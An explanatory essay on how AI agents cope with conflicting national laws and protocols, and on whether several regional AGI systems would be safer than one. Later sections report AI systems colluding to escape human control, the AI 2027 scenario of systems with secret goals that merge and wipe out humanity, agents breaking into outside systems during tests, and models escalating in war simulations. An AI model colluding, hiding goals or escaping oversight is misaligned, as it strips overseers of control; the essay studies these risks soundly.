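Suppose an agent behaves identically everywhere. Let F<sub>i</sub> be the set of actions that country i forbids, and R<sub>i</sub> the set that it requires. The agent can obey all n countries only if none of them requires an action that another forbids:

(R<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ R<sub>n</sub>) ∩ (F<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ F<sub>n</sub>) = ∅

Bans alone cannot break this condition. They limit what the agent can do, but it could obey all of them by doing nothing. Duties are harder to reconcile because they require the agent to act.

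An agent can sometimes obey two laws that seem to conflict. For example, if one country requires banks to record calls in which they give advice, and another forbids recording without consent, the agent can ask every caller for consent and end the call if the caller refuses.

A provider can resolve other conflicts by making the agent behave differently in each country. If one government requires a warning on medical answers and another forbids it, the provider can show the warning only in the first country. But this doesn't work when two governments claim authority over the same act.

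### A Canadian order and a French ban

The French cloud company OVHcloud has to obey more than one government. In April 2024 a Canadian court ordered the company and its Canadian subsidiary to give police the account data linked to four internet addresses. The data was on servers in France, Britain and Australia, according to heise's *Canadian Court*. But a French "blocking statute" forbids representatives of French companies to give foreign authorities information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or basic economic interests, except through official channels, according to the Law Gazette.

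OVH asked the police to use the legal-assistance treaty between the two countries, and France offered to speed up the request. The Ontario court upheld the order anyway. It ruled that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, that France rarely enforced its blocking statute, and that the police did not have to use the treaty. A Canadian privacy lawyer's blog post, *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), objects that a rarely enforced law is still a law, and that Canada would be outraged if a French court ordered a Toronto company to break Canadian law. In July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) announced that Canada had charged both companies with disobeying the order and obstructing justice. The companies intend to fight the charges.

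France was willing to send the data through the treaty, so the two governments disagreed only about how to send it. Treaties could therefore remove many such conflicts if they worked quickly. OVH says France would have needed a few weeks, which is fast for a police investigation but slow for an agent that finishes its work in minutes.

Other countries claim powers like Canada's. Osler, a Canadian law firm, notes that British law also provides a way to obtain data stored abroad, and that courts in one EU country can order a provider in another to produce evidence. A company that keeps logs of an agent's work in several countries could easily end up in OVH's position.

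### How much could one agent still do?

Suppose five countries each ban 10 per cent of the types of task an agent could do, and knowing one country's bans does not help predict another's. An agent that obeys all five sets of bans everywhere can do 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent, of them, while a version made for one country can do 90 per cent.

This advantage disappears if a task crosses all five countries, because the task must then be lawful in every one of them. The chance of that is again 59 per cent, whichever version starts the work.

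The result changes if the countries' bans overlap, as the table shows.

| How the five countries' bans overlap | Uniform agent, or any task that crosses all five countries | Regional version, on a task inside one country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five bar the same tasks | 90% | 90% |
| Half of each country's bans are common to all five, and the rest are independent | 72% | 90% |
| All the bans are independent | 59% | 90% |
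| No two countries bar the same task | 50% | 90% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how much cross-border tasks reduce what regional versions can do. With independent bans, if 5 per cent of tasks cross all five countries and the rest stay in one, regional versions can do about 88 per cent of all tasks. If half cross all five, they can do only about 75 per cent.

Duties can cause more problems than bans, because one country may require what another forbids. Suppose each country also imposes one duty, and each of the other four independently has a 10 per cent chance of forbidding it. That makes 20 possible conflicts, and the chance that none occurs is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 per cent. Real governments clash less often, because they seldom require what their main trading partners forbid.

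An agent that must obey several governments can do far more when they share laws. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries. If each country instead independently banned 10 per cent of task types, an agent that obeyed all 27 could do only 6 per cent of them. Some American rules are more fragmented. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that limits on who may give legal help vary across all 51 US jurisdictions, and these limits affect AI agents that assess people's legal problems.

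### The provider's four choices

A provider can apply the strictest rule everywhere, build regional versions, switch rules based on the user's location, or withdraw from a country. The table uses the independent bans from the illustration and covers only tasks that stay inside one country.

| Choice | Task types available | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strictest rule everywhere | 59% in all five countries | Users lose tasks that their own country allows |
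| Regional versions | 90% in each country | The provider must test and update five products |
| Routing by location | 90%, if the system picks the right law | The system may misjudge where the user is or which law applies |
| Withdrawal from one country | 66% in the other four under one uniform rule, and none in the fifth | People in the fifth country lose the product |

A provider can avoid the cost of training a separate model for each region by adapting a finished one with post-training. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. This version would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the Emirati government hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. The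 global ChatGPT would also remain available there and would show a notice when local law prevented it from answering.

On the day of that report, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set limits on such changes. No local version may help with persecution or mass surveillance. In consumer products, localisation may affect tone but not "the substance or balance of facts", and ChatGPT must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. The promise about facts covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, so it may not protect civil servants who use a government version.

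To route by location, the system must determine which location counts. A German on holiday in Tokyo might ask an American company's model, running on a server in Finland, to write about a neighbour in Brazil. The law could depend on where the user, the company, the server or the neighbour is. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) expects that AI systems will have to identify the jurisdiction for each action before applying its rules. The system may also lack a fact that the law depends on. In June 2026, Anthropic had to shut off two models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

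Apple chose partial withdrawal in June 2026, when it announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, but said it would not launch it on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. It argued that the European Commission's interpretation would force it to give any competing assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections, and said the Commission had rejected its plan for an 18-month rollout. The Commission replied that nothing in the Act stopped Apple from launching the assistant, and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

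The Act's duties cover Apple's iPhone and iPad software but not its Mac software, and Apple promised European Mac users the new assistant in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*. Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that China would also have to wait. In October, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought the EU would wait at least another five months or so, van Genabith (2026) reports in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*.

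The assistant was still unavailable on European iPhones in early November. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls Apple's explanation a pretext, because the company could have left out some features and had probably not finished the product. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has withheld a product to obey the law, to put pressure on regulators or to hide a delay. But withholding the assistant freed Apple from the duty, which applied only if it offered the assistant. OVH could not avoid its obligation this way, because it already held the data.

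### What agent protocols standardise

Agents reach tools and other agents through protocols, which are shared message formats. Anthropic introduced the most widely used protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to outside tools such as a calendar or a freight company's booking system. Developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

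Before using a protected tool, an agent requests permission from an authorisation server. This server may check with the user before issuing a token, a digital pass that works at one named tool server and covers only certain actions. If an agent with a token for comparing prices tries to make a booking, the tool server rejects the request and lists the extra permission needed. The agent can then request a wider token. The Model Context Protocol specification makes this system optional and lets whoever runs the authorisation server decide how it works.

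The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made agents check more carefully which authority has answered them. According to *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), this matters because one agent may use many tools, each with permissions controlled by a different organisation. The revision also made every request self-contained, so that any of a provider's machines can handle it. Each request now carries a label naming its operation, which network equipment can read without opening the message (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A company could use these labels to send payroll requests only to machines in Germany, but the protocol does not require it to.

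Google developed Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give work to another. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its abilities, its address and how to authenticate with it. Each task has its own identifier and status, and the agents exchange messages about it until the second agent returns a result. The Agentic AI Foundation says the first agent cannot see the second one's tools, memory, model or plan.

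Both protocols leave large gaps. MCP's core rules do not give an agent its own identity or provide a way for two agents to authenticate each other, according to *InterSAGE* (2026). A2A lets developers add extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) finds that none of the four official example extensions addresses governance.

### One shipment through three countries

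A medical supplier in Chicago might ask its agent to buy 500 infusion pumps from a factory in Shenzhen and have them delivered to a clinic in Hamburg.

The factory's agent first has to establish who is buying. An Agent Card shows how to reach the American agent, but not whether that agent represents a solvent company. Governments could issue identities to agents, but other countries would have to accept them for them to work abroad. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which examines a national identity system for agents in China, notes that a Chinese agent's identity is not automatically valid in Europe and that no mutual recognition agreements for agents exist. For now, the factory would have to rely on ordinary company registers and contracts.

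The Chicago agent then gets a token to book space on a ship. The freight company's computer accepts the token, but the token does not prove that the employee who started the agent was allowed to spend $400,000. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of current protocols, which can confirm technical permission but not who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority.

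The carrier needs the name and telephone number of a nurse who will receive the pumps. EU law allows companies to send personal data to China only under certain conditions, such as approved contract terms. The agent can avoid such a transfer by giving the factory only the clinic's address and sending the nurse's details to the German carrier. The protocols would also let the agent send those details to the factory, so its developer has to build in the safer choice.

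If the connection fails just after the agent pays, the agent may try again and pay twice. A unique number on each payment lets the bank reject the duplicate. Banks must also check the companies against sanctions lists, which differ between countries, so one bank may block a payment that another would accept.

The companies will want records in case something goes wrong. MCP now has standard labels that let engineers follow a request through every system it reaches, and is phasing out its own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a general standard. Neither standard determines who must keep the records, for how long, or which court can demand them. German companies generally have to delete personal data they no longer need, while an American court may expect a company to preserve the same data for a lawsuit.

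If the agent misreads the order and the pumps arrive set for 120 volts instead of Germany's 230, the clinic cannot sue the agent, because it is not a legal person. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not "agents" under common law, so the usual rules on when a broker's acts bind a client do not automatically apply. But most American states have laws that let software form a contract without human review, so the supplier would struggle to disown the order. The supplier could still blame the agent's developer, who might blame the factory's agent for a confusing reply.

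A judge would also have to separate jurisdiction (which court can hear the dispute) from applicable law (whose rules decide it). *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) lists separate EU regulations for each. China, Germany and the United States have all joined a United Nations convention on the sale of goods. It would probably govern the purchase from the factory unless the contract excluded it, but it has no special rule for mistakes by AI agents. The companies could avoid much of the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand on a court, a governing law and who pays for each agent's errors. Such a contract would not bind governments, so it could not protect the companies from an order like the one OVH received.

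### Could regional agents replace a single one?

The Chicago agent could instead give the Chinese part of the job to an agent in Shenzhen and the German part to one in Hamburg. Importers already do something similar when they hire local customs brokers, who know the rules and can carry insurance against their own mistakes.

Dividing the work can make some forbidden tasks lawful. An agent in Hamburg could check the clinic's records and send back only a yes or no, so the records never leave Germany. Suppose half of each country's bans in the five-country illustration concern data leaving the country, and local processing avoids all of those. Each country then bars only 5 per cent of task types, and the share of five-country tasks the agents can do rises from 59 to 77 per cent. But handovers introduce errors, and with four of them the gain disappears if each one fails more than about 6.5 per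 cent of the time.

Unlike telephone exchanges, agents have to interpret what they receive, so they can easily misunderstand one another. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes an agent that sends a correctly formatted request but writes a sentence where the tool expects one of a few fixed categories. If another agent reports "Low Risk", the protocols provide no way to demand proof of which data it analysed. The Chicago agent would have to trust the Hamburg agent's report that the pumps met German standards, or pay someone to check. Regions might also keep different protocols and translate between them, which would add another source of errors.

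Responsibility becomes harder to trace as the chain of agents grows. If the Shenzhen agent hires a third agent to find a cheaper truck, the Chicago supplier may not know that the third agent exists. Agency law already has rules on when a human agent may delegate work, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* suggests using such rules as a model for AI. Legislators would still have to decide who pays if an agent delegates without permission.

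*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* argues that a country with a strong rule of law must not help trace an agent's owner for a country without one, unless the owner gets equivalent legal protection. It therefore forecasts that the market for agents will split between countries with a strong rule of law and those without. If so, agents in Chicago and Hamburg might work together easily but struggle to deal with agents in Shenzhen. The forecast will look wrong if countries from the two groups start recognising each other's agents.

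Regional agents are a good substitute for a single agent if people can check each part of the work, for example by looking at a customs receipt or testing a pump. They are much less useful if the task requires seeing all the data together. A fraudster might use a different name in each of five countries and look innocent in all of them. An investigator could spot the pattern by comparing the full records, but five agents that each reported "nothing suspicious" would miss it.

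## Would several regional AGI systems be safer than one dominant system?

Several regional AGI systems might miss a problem that a single system would catch, but they are less likely to all make the same mistake. They would be safer than one system if the others could contain a failure in any of them, but more dangerous if a failure anywhere could harm the whole world, because every extra project adds another chance of failure. They might also not stay separate for long.

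### Why a singleton might form

A company can dominate the AI market and still obey governments. Its system would become a singleton only if nobody could overrule it. Bostrom sees a long trend towards larger political units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could extend the trend by helping a central authority enforce its rules, although cryptography might help people evade them. A state or company with a decisive lead in AI could also stop everyone else from catching up. Governments might instead create a singleton after a catastrophe, as they founded the League of Nations and the United Nations after the two world wars.

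The historical trend is weak evidence, because political units also break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires dissolved. It also cannot overrule a great power. A decisive technological lead seems a more plausible route to one dominant system.

A singleton could solve problems that states create by competing. In an arms race, each state builds weapons because it fears that others will, and all of them would be better off if they stopped together. A singleton could make everyone stop, so no AI developer would fall behind by pausing to test a dangerous model. Bostrom adds that it could prevent a wasteful race to colonise space and could stop a small group from using a technological lead to take most of the world's resources.

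### What could go wrong with a singleton

Other countries limit the damage that a bad government can do. People can emigrate, foreign ideas get in, and more successful neighbours show that another way of life is possible. East Germans could watch West German television, and in 1989 they began leaving in large numbers. Bostrom points out that these protections would not work against a bad singleton, because no independent country would be left.

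A singleton could also last forever if surveillance let it detect every challenge early. This would be dangerous even if its founders meant well, because it could lock in their mistakes. A permanent world authority founded in 1800 might have preserved slavery, and an AI system that permanently enforced today's values could similarly preserve errors that people have not yet recognised.

A single AI system could fail technically as well as morally. If one model ran the power grids, hospitals and armies of every country, a hidden flaw could affect them all at once, and there would be no independently built system to detect it or take over.

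### Why more competitors can mean less caution

Developers competing to be first have a reason to skimp on safety. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this incentive mathematically.

In this model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

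Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now has an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ / (en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the figure. The table applies the model's formulas to the case where µ is 2.

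| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Four teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Four teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

The risk of disaster is higher in every column when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak gambles by dropping precautions, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind drops them too.

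Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 3.1 per cent with four. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of four teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The model explains why racing is dangerous, but it cannot show that a single project would be safe. It assumes that a team taking every precaution never causes a disaster, and nobody knows how to achieve that with AGI. It also ends when the first team wins, so it leaves out the possibility that the winner abuses its power or that several systems coexist.

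### How regional systems could fail together

If several regions build AGI, their systems will have to deal with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing but choose incompatible ways of getting it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. GPT-3.5 is old, and better models could tell each other their plans, but two air-defence systems might have only seconds to do so.

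Conflict happens when agents have partly different goals and reach an outcome that is worse than one they could have agreed on. This can happen even if every AI system faithfully serves its own government. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, language models controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models tested escalated to some extent, even when peaceful options were available.

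Regional AGI systems that were supposed to check one another might instead collude, helping one another escape human control. This could be easier for systems built from the same base model, because they may be better at predicting each other. A possible example of collusion between simpler systems comes from German petrol stations, which began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose by 28 per cent.

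Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable systems would also be better at threatening rivals and hiding agreements.

### Is one 10 per cent risk better than four 5 per cent risks?

Suppose a single global project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide disaster, and each of four regional projects has a 5 per cent chance. If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one project causes a disaster is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 18.5 per cent. The single project is therefore safer than the four together, even though it is twice as risky as each regional project. Each regional project would have to reduce its risk to about 2.6 per cent for their combined risk to match that of the single project.

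The same odds are less worrying for shutdowns, because each shutdown harms only one provider's customers, whereas a virus that one region's system helped design could kill people everywhere.

The comparison changes if the projects share flaws or can contain one another's failures.

| Assumption about the four regional projects | Chance of at least one uncontained disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Their risks are independent | 18.5% |
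| Half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 12.1% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 5% |
| Risks are independent, and the other systems contain half of all failures | 9.6% |
| The same, but there is also a 5% chance of a disastrous war between regions | 14.1% |
| The same containment without the war, but racing doubles each project's risk | 18.5% |

Shared flaws make it less likely that any project fails, because failures happen together instead of separately, but much more likely that they all fail. If half of the risk is shared, the chance that all four projects fail is 2.5 per cent, compared with one in 160,000 if the risks are independent. Systems that share a flaw also cannot rescue one another from it.

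If the risks are independent, the regional projects are safer than the single one only if they contain at least 48 per cent of one another's failures. Containment seems possible for a slow failure, such as a system that gradually takes over other computers, because rival systems could find and remove it. It seems much less likely for a virus that spreads before anyone detects it.

### What if one region pulls ahead?

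The world might start with several AGI systems and end up with one. The United States already has far more computing power than other regions, and automated research could turn a small lead into a decisive one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a country that races for this advantage could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of its own system.

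The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A government that fears a rival's AI will soon find its nuclear submarines might also be quicker to attack in a crisis, even if the fear is unfounded. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could stop even a superintelligent AI, one vastly better than people at nearly everything, from disarming a nuclear power. They also doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race to build it could provoke China into competing.

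States might deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build an AI that could dominate the world, its rivals are in danger whether that state keeps control of the AI or loses it. They therefore have a reason to disrupt the project by secretly degrading its training runs, launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. If every state expects this response, none has much reason to try to build such an AI.

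Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let other states see what happens inside them. They note that the United States seriously considered a preventive attack to cripple China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

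In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that threats to attack AGI projects could prevent a race. But if developers learn to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, other governments could threaten them only with missiles. Those governments would then have to choose between accepting a rival's dominance and risking a war.

A more mathematical objection concerns retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates how valuable victory must be before a nuclear first strike is worthwhile:

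V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of acting. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worthwhile when victory is worth more than about 122. With a 10 per cent chance, victory must be worth more than 9,100. The paper assumes that the first country to control AGI would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. If the winner lost control of its AGI, the loser would suffer too, so waiting would not keep it safe.

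This is a good reason to doubt that fear of retaliation would deter a country from finishing AGI. It is a weaker objection to MAIM, which relies on sabotaging the project before it succeeds. The bigger problem for MAIM is that rivals would struggle to know when to act, because they can see a data centre but not what its chips are computing.

Accidents could also look like attacks. If one of the AI agents that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 had entered a Chinese laboratory's network, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for sabotage and retaliated with sabotage of its own.

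### Could rival systems bargain or merge?

Rival AI systems might make a deal with each other instead of competing until one wins. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes leading American and Chinese systems that have secretly developed their own goals. In one of its two endings, the two systems help their governments negotiate peace and design a joint successor. The successor is supposed to enforce the treaty, but it serves a compromise between the two systems' goals and later wipes out humanity.

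The scenario is invented, so it cannot show how likely this is. But it shows how regional systems could become a singleton without either government intending it, and why people could not rely on two rival systems to expose each other's lies if both would gain more from a deal.

A merger could be gradual and harmless. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might form if all advanced societies came to share the same basic values. It could also form through a code that requires its followers to treat one another better than outsiders. Once enough agents follow such a code and can check that others do, everyone else has a reason to join. Regional AI systems might, for example, agree to trade computing power only with systems that allow inspections.

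AI systems may eventually make more believable promises than governments can, perhaps by letting one another inspect their code. Hammond and colleagues note that most research on this is still theoretical. These promises could prevent wars, but they could also help systems collude against people. Governments that let AI systems negotiate would therefore need ways to check the results without relying on those systems.

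### Inspectors, chips and a joint project

Governments could also limit the danger by agreeing on rules and checking that everyone follows them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an international inspectorate, a bargain over chips and a joint project among American allies. The table compares these proposals with the talks between the United States and China.

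| Arrangement | What it would check | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectorate | Whether countries enforce agreed rules on large training runs and data centres | Secret data centres, small training runs and flaws that safety tests do not find |
| Chip bargain | Who holds advanced chips and whether anyone has moved or altered them | Chips that a country makes for itself |
| Allied project | Whether members do all their frontier training in the shared, guarded facilities | Projects in countries outside the alliance |
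| US–China talks | Nothing independently, since they rely on what each side chooses to report | Anything that either side hides |

The inspectorate would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It would compare data centres' reports with what inspectors found on site. It could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that responds late may be busy with a secret training run. If a tenth of a site's chips were being used for such a run, a random test of 50 chips would have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one of them. These checks work only at sites the inspectors know about.

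Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield's version for AI would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the inspectorate had approved their AI rules. Each chip would have its own identity number, and officials would track it from owner to owner.

The bargain would appeal most to countries that cannot make these chips, such as India or the Gulf states, and would have less influence over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they can already buy under licence, while China built up its own industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

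The allied project would begin with a pilot, expand if the pilot worked and gradually absorb its members' other frontier projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Belfield argues that the allied project would be safer and more legitimate than projects run by a single company or country. But until it reached agreements with adversaries, it might leave the world with two large and hostile teams. China might also merge its own labs in response, as it might to a single American project.

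All three proposals depend on frontier training still needing huge numbers of chips. Belfield admits that the case for them would be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. If efficiency keeps improving at the estimated pace, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 12,500 in two years, so inspectors could delay the spread of a dangerous ability but not prevent it.

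### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The idea of a US–China dialogue on frontier models came up at the presidential summit in Beijing in May 2026, mainly because of Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Cairo Review. After President Xi visited the White House in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

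Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human was involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported a week later that neither side had explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target, or that someone has five seconds to approve an AI system's list of targets. The agreement would also be hard to verify,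 because a software update could remove the need for approval without changing the weapon's appearance.

In the same week, the United States tightened its chip restrictions on China, including limits on the use of data centres abroad. Bessent saw no contradiction between competing on technology and agreeing on military safeguards. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington uses safety as a reason to keep China behind, Beijing will treat safety standards as a weapon. It sees more promise in a suggestion from Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, that the United States could use its lead to build an international safety body, possibly with China as a member.

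Armstrong and colleagues' model gives negotiators a reason to be careful about what they share. Sharing methods for testing AI systems could help both sides, but the leader might drop its precautions if shared results showed that a rival was only weeks behind. Deterrence by sabotage, however, requires each side to know what the other is building. Enforceable safety rules could reduce this conflict, because they would prevent a developer from dropping its precautions when it learned that a rival was close.

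The incident channel does not require either side to reveal how advanced its models are. It could prevent a disaster if an AI agent escaped from one country's test and entered the other's systems, provided officials reported the accident before the other side discovered it. They may hesitate unless the two governments agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
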